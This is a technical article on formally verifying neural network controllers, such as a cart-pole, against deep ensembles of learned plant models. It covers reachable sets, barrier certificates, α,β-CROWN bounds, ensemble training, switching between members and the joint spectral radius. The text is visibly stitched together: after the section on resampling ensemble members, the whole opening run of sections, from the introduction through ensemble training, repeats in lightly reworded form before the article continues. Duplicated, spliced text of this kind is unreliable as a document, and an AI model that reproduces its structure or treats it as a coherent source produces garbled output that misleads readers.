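# Verifying a Neural Controller Against a Deep Ensemble of Learned Plant Models

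## Learned plant models, deep ensembles and what closed-loop verification proves

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system that a controller steers, such as a drone or a robot arm. Many controllers are now neural networks, and even one that passes many test runs may still cause a crash from a starting state that wasn't tested. Formal verification replaces the test runs with a mathematical proof that covers every starting state in a given region. The proof needs a model of the plant, but for many machines nobody can write down good equations, so engineers train a second neural network on recorded motion and use it as the model. Because that network may be wrong, they often train several on the same data, called a deep ensemble, and look for a proof that holds for each one, or for the worst behavior they could produce together.

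### The closed loop and the safety question

In discrete time a plant is a rule for the next state,

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$ and $u_k$ is the control input. The cart-pole makes a convenient running picture. Shahid, Robison and colleagues, in *Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Ensembles for Decision Making in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, describe its state with four numbers (the pole's angle and angular velocity, the cart's position and velocity), and the input is a horizontal force on the cart. Their simulated cart has a mass of 1 kg, the pole has a mass of 0.1 kg and a length of 0.5 m, and they record the motion every 0.01 seconds. Friction enters through two small coefficients, 0.0005 for the cart on its track and 0.000002 for the pole at its joint, and they make it proportional to velocity because fancier friction laws would bring in discontinuities.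 In a simulation all of these numbers are on the page. On a real cart somebody would have to measure them, and real friction would probably not follow so tidy a law.

The neural controller is a function $u = \pi(x)$, a network that takes the four numbers and returns a force. Put it into the plant and the input disappears from the equation:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \pi(x_k)) = g(x_k).$$

This is the closed loop, in which the plant and the controller each take the other's output as input. The safety question is whether the loop, started from any state in a set $X_0$, stays out of an unsafe set $U$, either for $K$ steps or forever. For example, $X_0$ might contain every state with the pole within 0.1 radians of upright and the cart near the middle of its track, and $U$ every state with the pole tipped past 0.5 radians or the cart off the end. Simulation can find a state in $X_0$ from which the loop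 enters $U$, but it can't show that no such state exists, because $X_0$ contains infinitely many states.

### Two kinds of proof

For a fixed number of steps the natural object is the reachable set, all the states the loop can be in after $k$ steps. It starts at $R_0 = X_0$, and each later set is the image of the one before, $R_{k+1} = g(R_k)$. If none of $R_0, \dots, R_K$ touches $U$, the loop is safe for $K$ steps from every start. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, give the example of a drone that needs $K = 50$ steps to thread its way past some obstacles, and they ask for a proof that it hits nothing and never tilts too far in those 50 steps. What happens at step 51 is outside the proof. (At the cart-pole's sampling rate, 50 steps would be half a second.)

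A proof for all time needs an invariant set, a set of states that the loop never leaves once it is inside. The usual way to exhibit one is a barrier certificate: a function $h$ that is negative on every unsafe state and satisfies

$$h(x) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; h(g(x)) \ge 0 .$$

If $h \ge 0$ on all of $X_0$ as well, then by induction $h \ge 0$ at every state the system reaches. No state with $h \ge 0$ is unsafe, so the single-step check proves safety at all times. The sign is a convention, and some papers use the opposite one. For example, the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) puts the safe states where the barrier function is negative.

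In continuous time the condition limits how fast $h$ may fall. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write it as $\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,\pi(x)) \ge -\alpha h(x)$ for some $\alpha > 0$, so the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as the state nears the edge. For discrete time they build the invariant set from a function $V$ that measures distance from the target state in some suitable sense. They fix a box $B$ of states and a level $\rho$, and check that every $x$ in $B$ with $V(x) < \rho$ satisfies $g(x) \in B$ and $V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x)$, for some $\kappa > 0$. The states in $B$ with $V < \rho$ then form an invariant set, and $\rho - V$ serves as $h$.

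The hard part is finding the barrier function $h$. Wu and colleagues chose a finite horizon because, in their judgement, proving invariance has been extremely difficult for all but the simplest dynamics. They acknowledge that the finite horizon gives a weaker guarantee.

### Over-approximation

Computing the exact reachable set of a loop that contains neural networks is generally infeasible, so a verifier computes a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. A small example shows how much larger. The plant is one-dimensional, $x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k$, and its state drifts away from zero without control. The controller has two ReLU neurons (a ReLU outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise) and computes $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which equals $-x$. The loop is therefore $x_{k+1} = 0.2\,x_k$, and the starting interval $[-1,1]$ shrinks to $[-0.2, 0.2]$ in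 one step. The unsafe states are those with $|x| > 2$.

The crudest bounding method propagates intervals through the loop one operation at a time. Each neuron's output lies in $[0,1]$, so $u$ lies in $[-1,1]$, and the next state lies in $[-2.2, 2.2]$. That interval overlaps the unsafe set, so the method cannot verify a loop that is plainly safe, because it does not account for how $u$ depends on $x$.

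The family of methods behind α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, keeps that dependence by bounding each neuron between two straight lines. On $[-1,1]$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies below $0.5x + 0.5$ and above $\alpha x$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. When these lines are substituted into the sum with $\alpha = 0.7$, the terms in $x$ cancel, which leaves $[-0.5, 0.5]$. This bound is tight enough to complete the proof. It also proves safety for all time, since $[-1,1]$ maps into itself ($h(x) = 1 - |x|$ is a barrier certificate). If $0.5$ were still too loose, the verifier could split the starting interval at zero. Every neuron is exactly linear on each half, so the bounds would be the true $[-0.2, 0.2]$. α,β-CROWN does this splitting automatically on a GPU, for tens of thousands of pieces at a time.

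If the computed set does not intersect $U$, neither does the exact set inside it, so the loop is safe from every initial state. If the computed set intersects $U$, either some initial state leads to an unsafe state or the bounds were loose. α,β-CROWN accordingly returns "verified", "falsified" when a search by gradient descent finds a concrete initial state that violates the property, or "unknown" when the time budget runs out first.

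Looseness grows with the horizon because each step starts from the already inflated set of the step before. Wu and colleagues used five existing methods to train controllers for a simulated two-dimensional drone that dodges moving obstacles, then sampled ten million starting states. Each controller was safe for 50 steps on more than 99% of the samples. Over those 50 steps, the verifier could certify 57.1% of the starting region for one controller and 0.0% for the other four. Some of that gap reflects real failures, since a piece of the region that contains even one unsafe start cannot pass, but most of it probably does not.

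To fix this, they trained for tight bounds as well as good driving. Their method verified the whole region for 50 steps, using two controllers that each handled part of the starting states. Training for tight bounds can lower performance. In a lane-following task, their controller was verified over the whole starting region for 80 steps, while no baseline got past 8, but it earned an average reward of 214, compared with 320 or more for every baseline.

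### Why the plant model is itself a network

All of this assumes that somebody can write down $f$. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) work on robots that push a T-shaped block across a surface, the kind of setting they describe as infeasible to model analytically. An engineer can instead learn a dynamics model by recording many triples of state, input and next state, and training a network to predict the next state from the other two. Shahid and colleagues did this for the cart-pole with 500 seconds of simulated motion under an oscillating force, about 50,000 steps, and trained the network to predict the change in each of the four numbers that make up the state.

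There is a more mundane reason too, which is that current verifiers digest networks very well. The drone and car models of Wu and colleagues come from known equations, and they approximated those equations with ReLU networks anyway. Their paper assumes that the network is the transition function and is "known for verification purposes". That is a reasonable assumption for a paper about verification, but it moves the difficulty somewhere else. Manganaris and colleagues count the need for highly accurate, deterministic models as a fundamental limit of methods that push sets through a loop, and note that most successes have come in small simulated domains. (Shen and Chou have since gone up to 72 dimensions and on to hardware.)

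Accurate one-step predictions can also make a learned model look better than it is. Shahid and colleagues found their cart-pole predictions accurate one step ahead, but when the model runs on its own output, each error feeds into the next prediction. They had planned to evaluate 100 seconds of motion but cut this to 10 because every method's prediction intervals had blown up before then.

### Training a deep ensemble

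The standard way to build a deep ensemble comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), a DeepMind paper published at NeurIPS 2017. The method is an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which compute a probability distribution over a network's weights and are slow and awkward to train. It trains $M$ ordinary networks separately on the whole dataset, each with different random starting weights and its own shuffled data order, and pools their predictions. The recommended default is $M = 5$.

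Training on the same data yields different networks because the training loss has many minima, and the starting weights largely decide which one a run ends in. Where data are plentiful, the resulting networks, the ensemble members $f_1, \dots, f_M$, predict nearly the same thing. Away from the data, training does not force their predictions to agree, and the distance between those predictions is the ensemble's spread.

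Some engineers add variety by training each member on its own resample, $N$ points drawn with replacement from the $N$ data points. The chance that a given point is drawn at least once is $1 - (1 - 1/N)^N$, which tends to $1 - 1/e \approx 0.632$ as $N$ grows, so each member sees only about 63% of the distinct data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their results worse on standard prediction benchmarks. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, resampled for simulated robots and found five members enough in all their experiments. Because the tasks were different, I would not call this a contradiction.

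## Learned plant models, deep ensembles and what closed-loop verification proves

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system that a controller steers, such as a drone, a robot arm, or a cart with a pole balanced on top. Many controllers are now neural networks, and even if one passes every test run, the plant may still crash from a starting state that nobody tried. Formal verification replaces the test runs with a mathematical proof that covers every starting state in a given region. The proof needs a model of the plant. For many machines nobody can write down good equations, so engineers train a second neural network on recorded motion and use it as the model. Because that network may be wrong, they often train several on the same data, which together are called a deep ensemble. They then look for a proof that holds against each network, or against the worst behavior the networks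 could produce together.

### The closed loop and the safety question

In discrete time a plant is a rule for the next state,

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$ and $u_k$ is the control input. The cart-pole makes a convenient running picture. Shahid, Robison and colleagues, in *Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Ensembles for Decision Making in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, describe its state with four numbers (the pole's angle and angular velocity, the cart's position and velocity), and the input is a horizontal force on the cart. Their simulated cart has a mass of 1 kg, the pole has a mass of 0.1 kg and a length of 0.5 m, and they record the motion every 0.01 seconds. Friction enters through two small coefficients, 0.0005 for the cart on its track and 0.000002 for the pole at its joint, and they make it proportional to velocity to avoid discontinuities.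 In a simulation all of these numbers are on the page. On a real cart somebody would have to measure them, and real friction would probably not follow so tidy a law.

The neural controller is a function $u = \pi(x)$, a network that takes the four numbers and returns a force. Put it into the plant and the input disappears from the equation:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \pi(x_k)) = g(x_k).$$

This is the closed loop, in which the plant and controller each take the other's output as input. The starting states form a set $X_0$, for example every state with the pole within 0.1 radians of upright and the cart near the middle of its track. The unsafe states form a set $U$, for example every state with the pole tipped past 0.5 radians or the cart off the end of the track. The safety question is whether the loop stays out of $U$ from every state in $X_0$, either for $K$ steps or forever. Because $X_0$ contains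 infinitely many states, simulation can find a starting state that leads to $U$ but can't prove that there are none.

### Two kinds of proof

For a fixed number of steps the natural object is the reachable set, all the states the loop can be in after $k$ steps. It starts at $R_0 = X_0$, and each later set is the image of the one before, $R_{k+1} = g(R_k)$. If none of $R_0, \dots, R_K$ touches $U$, the loop is safe for $K$ steps from every start. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, give the example of a drone that needs $K = 50$ steps to thread its way past some obstacles, and they ask for a proof that it hits nothing and never tilts too far in those 50 steps. What happens at step 51 is outside the proof. (At the cart-pole's sampling rate, 50 steps would be half a second.)

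A proof for all time needs an invariant set, a set of states that the loop never leaves once it is inside. The usual way to exhibit one is a barrier certificate: a function $h$ that is negative on every unsafe state and satisfies

$$h(x) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; h(g(x)) \ge 0 .$$

If $h \ge 0$ on all of $X_0$ as well, then by induction every state the system reaches has $h \ge 0$. No state with $h \ge 0$ is unsafe, so checking a single step proves safety for all time. The sign is a convention, and some papers flip it. For example, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey of the field by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), puts the safe states where the barrier function is negative.

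In continuous time the condition becomes a limit on how fast $h$ may fall. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) gives it as $\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,\pi(x)) \ge -\alpha h(x)$ for some $\alpha > 0$, so the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as the state nears the edge of the set. For discrete time, the paper builds the invariant set from a function $V$ that is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. It fixes a box $B$ of states and a level $\rho$, and checks that for every $x$ in $B$ with $V(x) < \rho$, the next state $g(x)$ is still in $B$ and $V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x)$, for some constant $\kappa > 0$. The states in $B$ with $V < \rho$ then form an invariant set, and $\rho - V$ serves as $h$.

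The difficulty is finding $h$. Wu and colleagues chose the finite horizon because, in their judgement, invariance has proved extremely hard to use beyond the simplest dynamics, and they concede that the resulting guarantee is weaker.

### Over-approximation

Computing the exact reachable set of a loop that contains neural networks is generally infeasible, so a verifier computes a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. A small example shows how much larger that set can be. The plant is one-dimensional, $x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k$, and drifts away from zero without control. The controller has two ReLU neurons (a ReLU outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise), $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. This equals $u = -x$, so the loop is $x_{k+1} = 0.2\,x_k$ and the starting interval $[-1,1]$ shrinks to $[-0.2, 0.2]$ in one step. Let the unsafe states be those with $|x|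 > 2$.

The simplest bounding method propagates intervals one operation at a time. Each neuron's output lies in $[0,1]$, so $u$ lies in $[-1,1]$ and the next state lies in $[-2.2, 2.2]$. That interval overlaps the unsafe set, so the method cannot prove the loop safe, even though it is. The bound is too loose because the calculation ignores the dependence of $u$ on $x$.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, keeps that dependence by bounding each neuron between two straight lines. On $[-1,1]$ the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies below $0.5x + 0.5$ and above $\alpha x$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Carry these lines through the sum with $\alpha = 0.7$ and the terms in $x$ cancel, which leaves $[-0.5, 0.5]$. Now the proof goes through, and it even gives safety for ever, since $[-1,1]$ maps into itself ($h(x) = 1 - |x|$ is a barrier certificate). If 0.5 were still too loose,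 the verifier could cut the starting interval at zero. On each half every neuron is exactly linear, and the bounds come out at the true $[-0.2, 0.2]$. α,β-CROWN does this cutting automatically and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

If the computed set does not intersect $U$, neither does the exact set inside it, and the loop is safe from every starting state. If the computed set does intersect $U$, either some starting state leads to an unsafe state or the bounds were loose. α,β-CROWN therefore has three outcomes: verified, falsified (a search finds a starting state that violates the property), and unknown (the time budget runs out first).

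Looseness tends to grow with the horizon because each step starts from the already inflated set of the step before. Wu and colleagues trained controllers with five existing methods for a task where a simulated two-dimensional drone dodges moving obstacles, then sampled ten million starting states. Judging by those samples, each controller was safe for 50 steps on more than 99% of the starting region. The verifier could certify 0.0% of the region over those 50 steps for four of the controllers and 57.1% for the fifth. Some of that gap reflects real failures, since a piece of the region that contains even one unsafe start cannot be certified, but most of it probably does not.

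To fix this, they trained for tight bounds as well as good driving, and their own method verified the whole region for 50 steps, using two controllers that split the starting states between them. Training for tight bounds can reduce performance. In a lane-following task, their controller passed verification for 80 steps, while no baseline passed for more than 8 over the whole starting region. However, it earned an average reward of 214, compared with 320 or more for every baseline.

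### Why the plant model is itself a network

All of this assumes that we can write $f$ down. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses learned models where analytical modelling is infeasible, and its tasks include pushing a block across a surface. To learn a dynamics model, an engineer records many triples of state, input and next state, and trains a network to predict the next state from the other two. Shahid and colleagues did this for the cart-pole with 500 seconds of simulated motion under an oscillating force, about 50,000 steps, and trained the network to predict the change in each of the four state variables.

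There is a more mundane reason too, which is that current verifiers handle networks very well. The drone and car models of Wu and colleagues come from known equations, and they approximated those equations with ReLU networks anyway. Their method assumes that the transition function is such a network and is "known for verification purposes". That is reasonable in a paper about verification, but it moves the difficulty somewhere else. Manganaris and colleagues count the need for highly accurate, deterministic models as a fundamental limit of methods that push sets through a loop, and note that most successes have come in small simulated domains. (The experiments of Shen and Chou go up to 72 dimensions and include real hardware.)

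One-step accuracy can also overstate how well a learned model predicts. Shahid and colleagues found their cart-pole predictions accurate one step ahead, but when the model runs on its own output, each error feeds into the next prediction. They had planned to evaluate 100 seconds of motion but cut this to 10 because the prediction intervals of every method they tried had diverged before then.

### Training a deep ensemble

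The standard way to build a deep ensemble comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell's *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016, published at NeurIPS 2017). They wanted an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over a network's weights and are slower and harder to train. They train $M$ networks separately on the whole dataset, each with different random starting weights and its own shuffled data order, and combine the predictions. They recommend $M = 5$ by default.

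Networks trained on the same data can differ because the training loss has many minima, and the starting weights largely determine which one a given run ends in. The resulting networks, the members $f_1, \dots, f_M$, tend to predict nearly the same thing where data are plentiful. Away from the data, training does not force them to agree. The distance between their predictions is the ensemble's spread.

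Some engineers add variety by training each ensemble member on its own resample, made by drawing $N$ points with replacement from the $N$ available. A given point appears in a resample with probability $1 - (1 - 1/N)^N$, which tends to $1 - 1/e \approx 0.632$ as $N$ grows, so each member sees only about 63% of the distinct data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their results worse. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) still resampled in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, and five members were enough in all their experiments. The two findings need not conflict, because the first came from prediction benchmarks and the second from simulated robots.

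The 2018 paper by Chua and colleagues made ensembles of dynamics models popular in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error. On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, its method needed an eighth as much data as one leading model-free algorithm and 1/125 as much as another. The method planned by sampling possible futures from the ensemble's members and picking the actions that did best on average. A proof has to cover every possible future, not only the sampled ones.

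### Noise and ignorance

An ensemble of this kind separates two sorts of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the plant, such as a gust of wind, that can make the same state and input lead to different next states, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of how the plant behaves because the data have not yet determined it, so it should vanish with unlimited data.

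Each member outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ for the next state. With $\mu_*$ for the average of the means, the variance of the pooled prediction splits into two parts:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (\mu_i - \mu_*)^2 .$$

The left-hand sum is the members' average estimate of the noise variance, and the right-hand sum is the spread of their mean predictions. Suppose five members predict a pole angle of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14 radians, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise part is 0.0001 and the spread part is 0.0002, so two thirds of the variance comes from lack of knowledge rather than noise. Shahid and colleagues trained ensembles on cart-pole data with no noise, a little noise and a lot. The members agreed on one-step predictions, so the uncertainty bands grew with the noise and almost disappeared without it. Over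 many steps, the spread between members also contributed to the bands.

A verifier can treat noise as a disturbance $w_k$ that takes any value in a bounded set and can change at every step. Li and colleagues show how to check a loop $x_{k+1} = g(x_k, w_k)$ over all states and disturbances together. Errors caused by ignorance of the plant, however, persist from step to step and do not average out. For example, if the real joint has twice the friction of the model, it does so at every step.

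### A proof about a model

Each of these proofs is about $g$, which contains a model of the plant, so a proof can be correct for the model and still not hold for the real plant. In the earlier one-dimensional example, suppose the engineer's network learned a coefficient of 1.2, but the true coefficient is 2.3. With the same controller, the true loop is $x_{k+1} = 1.3\,x_k$. A trajectory that starts at 0.5 passes 2 and enters the unsafe set on the sixth step.

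The ensemble is meant to address this by representing several possible plants at once. Suppose five members have learned 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.9. The controller passes against all of them but still fails on the true plant. Had one member learned 2.4, the verifier could have returned a starting state from which the controller fails. The value of the check therefore depends on which behaviours the engineer builds from the members (one member for the whole run, a different one at each step, or a blend) and on whether the members' spread extends to the true plant.

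## One member, a sequence of members, or a mixture: what counts as a possible plant

Five trained networks give five predictions of the next state, but a closed-loop run lasts many steps, so someone has to choose how to link the predictions from one step to the next. Each choice produces a different set of possible runs, and a controller can pass against one set and fail against another.

The controller and member $i$ form the closed loop $g_i(x) = f_i(x, \pi(x))$. Every member receives the same state and therefore the same control input, so blending the members' predictions is the same as blending their closed loops.

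### Four sets of runs

In the fixed-member set, one member governs the whole run:

$$x_{k+1} = g_i(x_k), \quad \text{the same } i \text{ for every } k.$$

From a given starting state this set contains only $M$ runs. In the switching set, any member may govern any step:

$$x_{k+1} = g_{i_k}(x_k), \quad i_k \in \{1,\dots,M\} \text{ free at every } k.$$

Now there can be $M^K$ runs of length $K$. With five members and 50 steps that is about $9 \times 10^{34}$, so nobody can check them one at a time. In the hull, the next state may be any weighted average of the predictions, and the weights may change from step to step:

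$$x_{k+1} = \sum_{i=1}^M \lambda_{k,i}\, g_i(x_k), \quad \lambda_{k,i} \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_{k,i} = 1.$$

The box treats each coordinate $j$ of the state separately and allows anything between the lowest and the highest prediction:

$$\min_i g_{i,j}(x_k) \;\le\; x_{k+1,j} \;\le\; \max_i g_{i,j}(x_k).$$

The switching set contains the fixed-member set, the hull contains the switching set, and the box contains the hull. A run under a single member is a sequence of members that never changes. A sequence of members is a blend that puts all its weight on one member at each step. Every blend lies in the box because a weighted average of several numbers lies between the smallest and the largest of them. A safety proof for the box therefore covers the other three sets. A crash under a single member is a counterexample for all four sets, but a crash in the box may come from a run that no blend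 of members could produce.

The box can also be the members' mean plus or minus $c$ standard deviations, and then whether it contains every member's prediction depends on $c$. One of $M$ numbers can lie at most $\sqrt{M-1}$ standard deviations from their mean, so $c = 2$ is always enough for five members, but a smaller $c$ may not be. The five pole angles from 0.10 to 0.14 radians in the earlier example have a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.014. With $c = 1$ the interval runs from about 0.106 to 0.134, which leaves out two of the five angles.

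### What each set assumes about the plant

The fixed-member set assumes that the plant is one unknown system that does not change, and that one of the members models it correctly. The first assumption is often reasonable. Chua and colleagues relied on it in one variant of their planning method, where each of 20 simulated runs drew one of the five members at the start and kept it to the end, reasoning that the true dynamics do not vary with time. In another variant, each run drew a new member at random at every step.

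The two variants show why a set of runs and a random sample from it need separate treatment. Suppose five members predict a position and differ only in a constant drift of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 or 0.02 per step. After 100 steps, the final positions have a standard deviation of 1.41 if each run keeps its member, but only 0.14 if each run redraws its member at every step, because the errors mostly cancel. The sample from the switching set is therefore much less spread out, although that set contains every fixed-member run, including those that end at −2 and 2. Chua and colleagues found that their choice of sampling scheme made only a minor difference to performance compared with the choice of model, but they were planning for a good average result, whereas a proof has to cover the worst run in the set.

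The second half of the fixed-member belief, that one member models the plant correctly, is hard to defend. Suppose one member is accurate when the pole is near upright and another when the cart is moving fast. The plant itself doesn't change, but the member it resembles does as the run moves between regions of states. The run is then in the switching set, but no single member reproduces it.

Even this is too narrow when the real plant lies between members. Suppose two members have learned the cart-pole perfectly except for the friction between cart and track. One has a value of 0.0004 and the other 0.0006, while the real value is 0.0005. Friction proportional to velocity enters the acceleration linearly, so over a short step the true next state lies almost exactly halfway between the two predictions. The hull contains that plant. More generally, it contains every run of any plant whose next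 state, at each state the run visits, is a weighted average of the members' predictions there.

The box adds runs in which the pole's angle follows one member while the cart's velocity follows another. These runs are hard to justify physically, since the same forces move the pole and the cart. The box is convenient, though, because it needs only two numbers per coordinate and verifiers that propagate intervals can use it directly.

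### Two members that pass and a plant between them that fails

Consider a state with two coordinates, a safe set $|x_1| \le 3$, $|x_2| \le 3$, and two members whose closed loops are linear:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both members predict that each coordinate, on its own, halves at every step. In $A_1$ the second coordinate also affects the first, while in $A_2$ the first affects the second.

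From $(1,1)$, $A_1$ takes the state to $(2.5, 0.5)$, then $(2.25, 0.25)$, then $(1.625, 0.125)$. After $k$ steps the state is $0.5^k(1+4k,\; 1)$. Its first coordinate peaks at 2.5, and both coordinates decay to zero. $A_2$ gives the same trajectory with the coordinates swapped, so both members pass for all time. They also pass from every start with both coordinates between −1 and 1, because the matrices have no negative entries, which makes $(1,1)$ the worst of these starts.

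Now let $A_1$ govern the first step and $A_2$ the second. The state goes to $(2.5, 0.5)$ and then to

$$(0.5 \times 2.5,\;\; 2 \times 2.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5) = (1.25,\; 5.25),$$

which is outside the safe set. If the members keep alternating, the state grows without limit. The plant doesn't have to change over time for this to happen. Take a plant that follows $A_1$ wherever $|x_1| \le |x_2|$ and $A_2$ everywhere else. It is one fixed rule, it agrees exactly with one of the verified members at every state, and from $(1,1)$ it produces the alternating run.

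A plant that is exactly the average of the two fails as well:

$$\bar A = \tfrac12(A_1 + A_2) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The average plant multiplies $(1,1)$ by 1.5, its larger eigenvalue, so the state goes to $(1.5, 1.5)$, $(2.25, 2.25)$ and $(3.375, 3.375)$, leaving the safe set at step 3. In each member the coupling runs one way, so a disturbance passes from one coordinate to the other once and dies out. In the average plant the coupling runs both ways at half strength, so each coordinate amplifies the other. Neither member contains that feedback, so checking each member alone can't reveal it, and a controller that passes every member can still fail on a plant between them.

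A tempting repair is to compute the members' runs separately and take the convex hull of the results, that is, all weighted averages of the states they reach. At step 1 this works, since $(1.5, 1.5)$ is the midpoint of $(2.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2.5)$. At step 2 the members are at $(2.25, 0.25)$ and $(0.25, 2.25)$. Every point between those two has coordinates that add up to 2.5, while the average plant is at $(2.25, 2.25)$, where they add up to 4.5. Pooling the members' states from all steps does not help either, because their coordinates never add up to more than 3. The blending has to happen inside the loop, at every step, before the next prediction. Expanding the square of the average matrix shows what goes missing otherwise:

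$$\bar A^2 = \tfrac14\left(A_1^2 + A_2^2 + A_1A_2 + A_2A_1\right).$$

The terms $A_1^2$ and $A_2^2$ come from running each member on its own. The other two terms come from runs that switch between members. These runs take $(1,1)$ to $(5.25, 1.25)$ and $(1.25, 5.25)$, and they account for most of the average plant's state at step 2.

The table gives the largest coordinate that each set of runs can reach from $(1,1)$, with the average plant for comparison. The last column gives the worst run's long-term growth factor per step.

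| Possible plants | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Long-run factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-member set | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.625 | 0.5 |
| Average plant alone | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.375 | 1.5 |
| Switching set | 2.5 | 5.25 | 11.125 | 2.118 |
| Hull | 2.5 | 5.25 | 11.125 | 2.118 |
| Box | 2.5 | 6.25 | 15.625 | 2.5 |

The box is larger than the hull because it lets both coordinates take their highest predictions at once, which allows the state to reach $(2.5, 2.5)$ after one step. The switching set agrees with the hull here because of a general theorem for linear loops.

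### The joint spectral radius

Control theory has long studied such sets of runs through switched systems, whose rule of motion can change abruptly between several modes. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a car with a manual gearbox, whose response to the throttle depends on the gear. In an ensemble, switching represents uncertainty about which member applies, but the mathematics is the same. The book chapter *Hybrid Dynamical Systems* recommends allowing every possible sequence of modes when the engineer does not know the switching rule, and it warns that a system can be unstable under switching even when every mode is exponentially stable.

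For a single matrix, the spectral radius (the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue) gives the long-run growth factor per step. Both eigenvalues of $A_1$ are 0.5, so its runs eventually halve at every step. For several matrices the corresponding number is the joint spectral radius, which Gian-Carlo Rota and Gilbert Strang introduced in the early 1960s. Blondel and Nesterov (2008), in *Computationally efficient approximations of the joint spectral radius*, define it as

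$$\rho(A_1,\dots,A_M) = \limsup_{k\to\infty}\; \max_{\sigma}\; \|A_{\sigma_k}\cdots A_{\sigma_2}A_{\sigma_1}\|^{1/k},$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all sequences of $k$ members. It is the growth factor of the worst sequence, and every switching run converges to zero exactly when it is below 1.

Two standard bounds determine the joint spectral radius in the example. The long-run growth factor per step of any repeated sequence is a lower bound. Repeating $A_1$ then $A_2$ multiplies the state by 4.486 every two steps in the long run, or by 2.118 per step. The most that any one matrix can stretch a vector in a single step is an upper bound. This is also 2.118 for both $A_1$ and $A_2$, so the joint spectral radius is exactly $1 + \sqrt5/2 \approx 2.118$, and no sequence grows faster in the long run than alternating the two matrices.

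The average plant's eigenvalue of 1.5 lies below this number, and it had to. Blondel and Nesterov prove that the spectral radius of any weighted average of matrices is at most their joint spectral radius. Their lemma concerns weights that stay the same throughout the run. The hull allows weights that change at every step, and the proof in *Switching-Geometry Analysis of Deflated Q-Value Iteration* (2026) covers these too. Let $B_j = \sum_i \lambda_{j,i}A_i$ be the blend at step $j$. Multiplying out $k$ steps gives

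$$B_k\cdots B_1 = \sum_{i_1,\dots,i_k} \Big(\prod_{j=1}^k \lambda_{j,i_j}\Big) A_{i_k}\cdots A_{i_1}.$$

The coefficients are non-negative, and they add up to 1 because their sum factors into $k$ sums that each equal 1. A run with changing blends is therefore a weighted average of switching runs, so its norm cannot exceed the largest of theirs. The hull contains the switching set, so its worst-case growth cannot be slower. The joint spectral radius of a finite set of matrices thus equals that of its convex hull.

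The equality holds for the fastest-growing sequence but not for the slowest-growing one, whose growth factor is the lower spectral radius. *Hourglass alternative and the finiteness conjecture for the spectral characteristics of sets* (2015) gives the identity matrix $I$ and its negative $-I$ as a counterexample. Every switching sequence keeps the length of the state constant, while the average of the two matrices is zero and sends any state to the origin in one step. Verifying the controller only against the ensemble's mean prediction is unsafe for a similar reason. If one member's closed loop is $x_{k+1} = 1.1x_k$ and the other's is $x_{k+1} = -1.1x_k$, both diverge, but the mean plant reaches zero in one step. The mean is better than both members here but was worse than either in the earlier two-matrix example, so neither checking the mean nor checking the members can replace the other.

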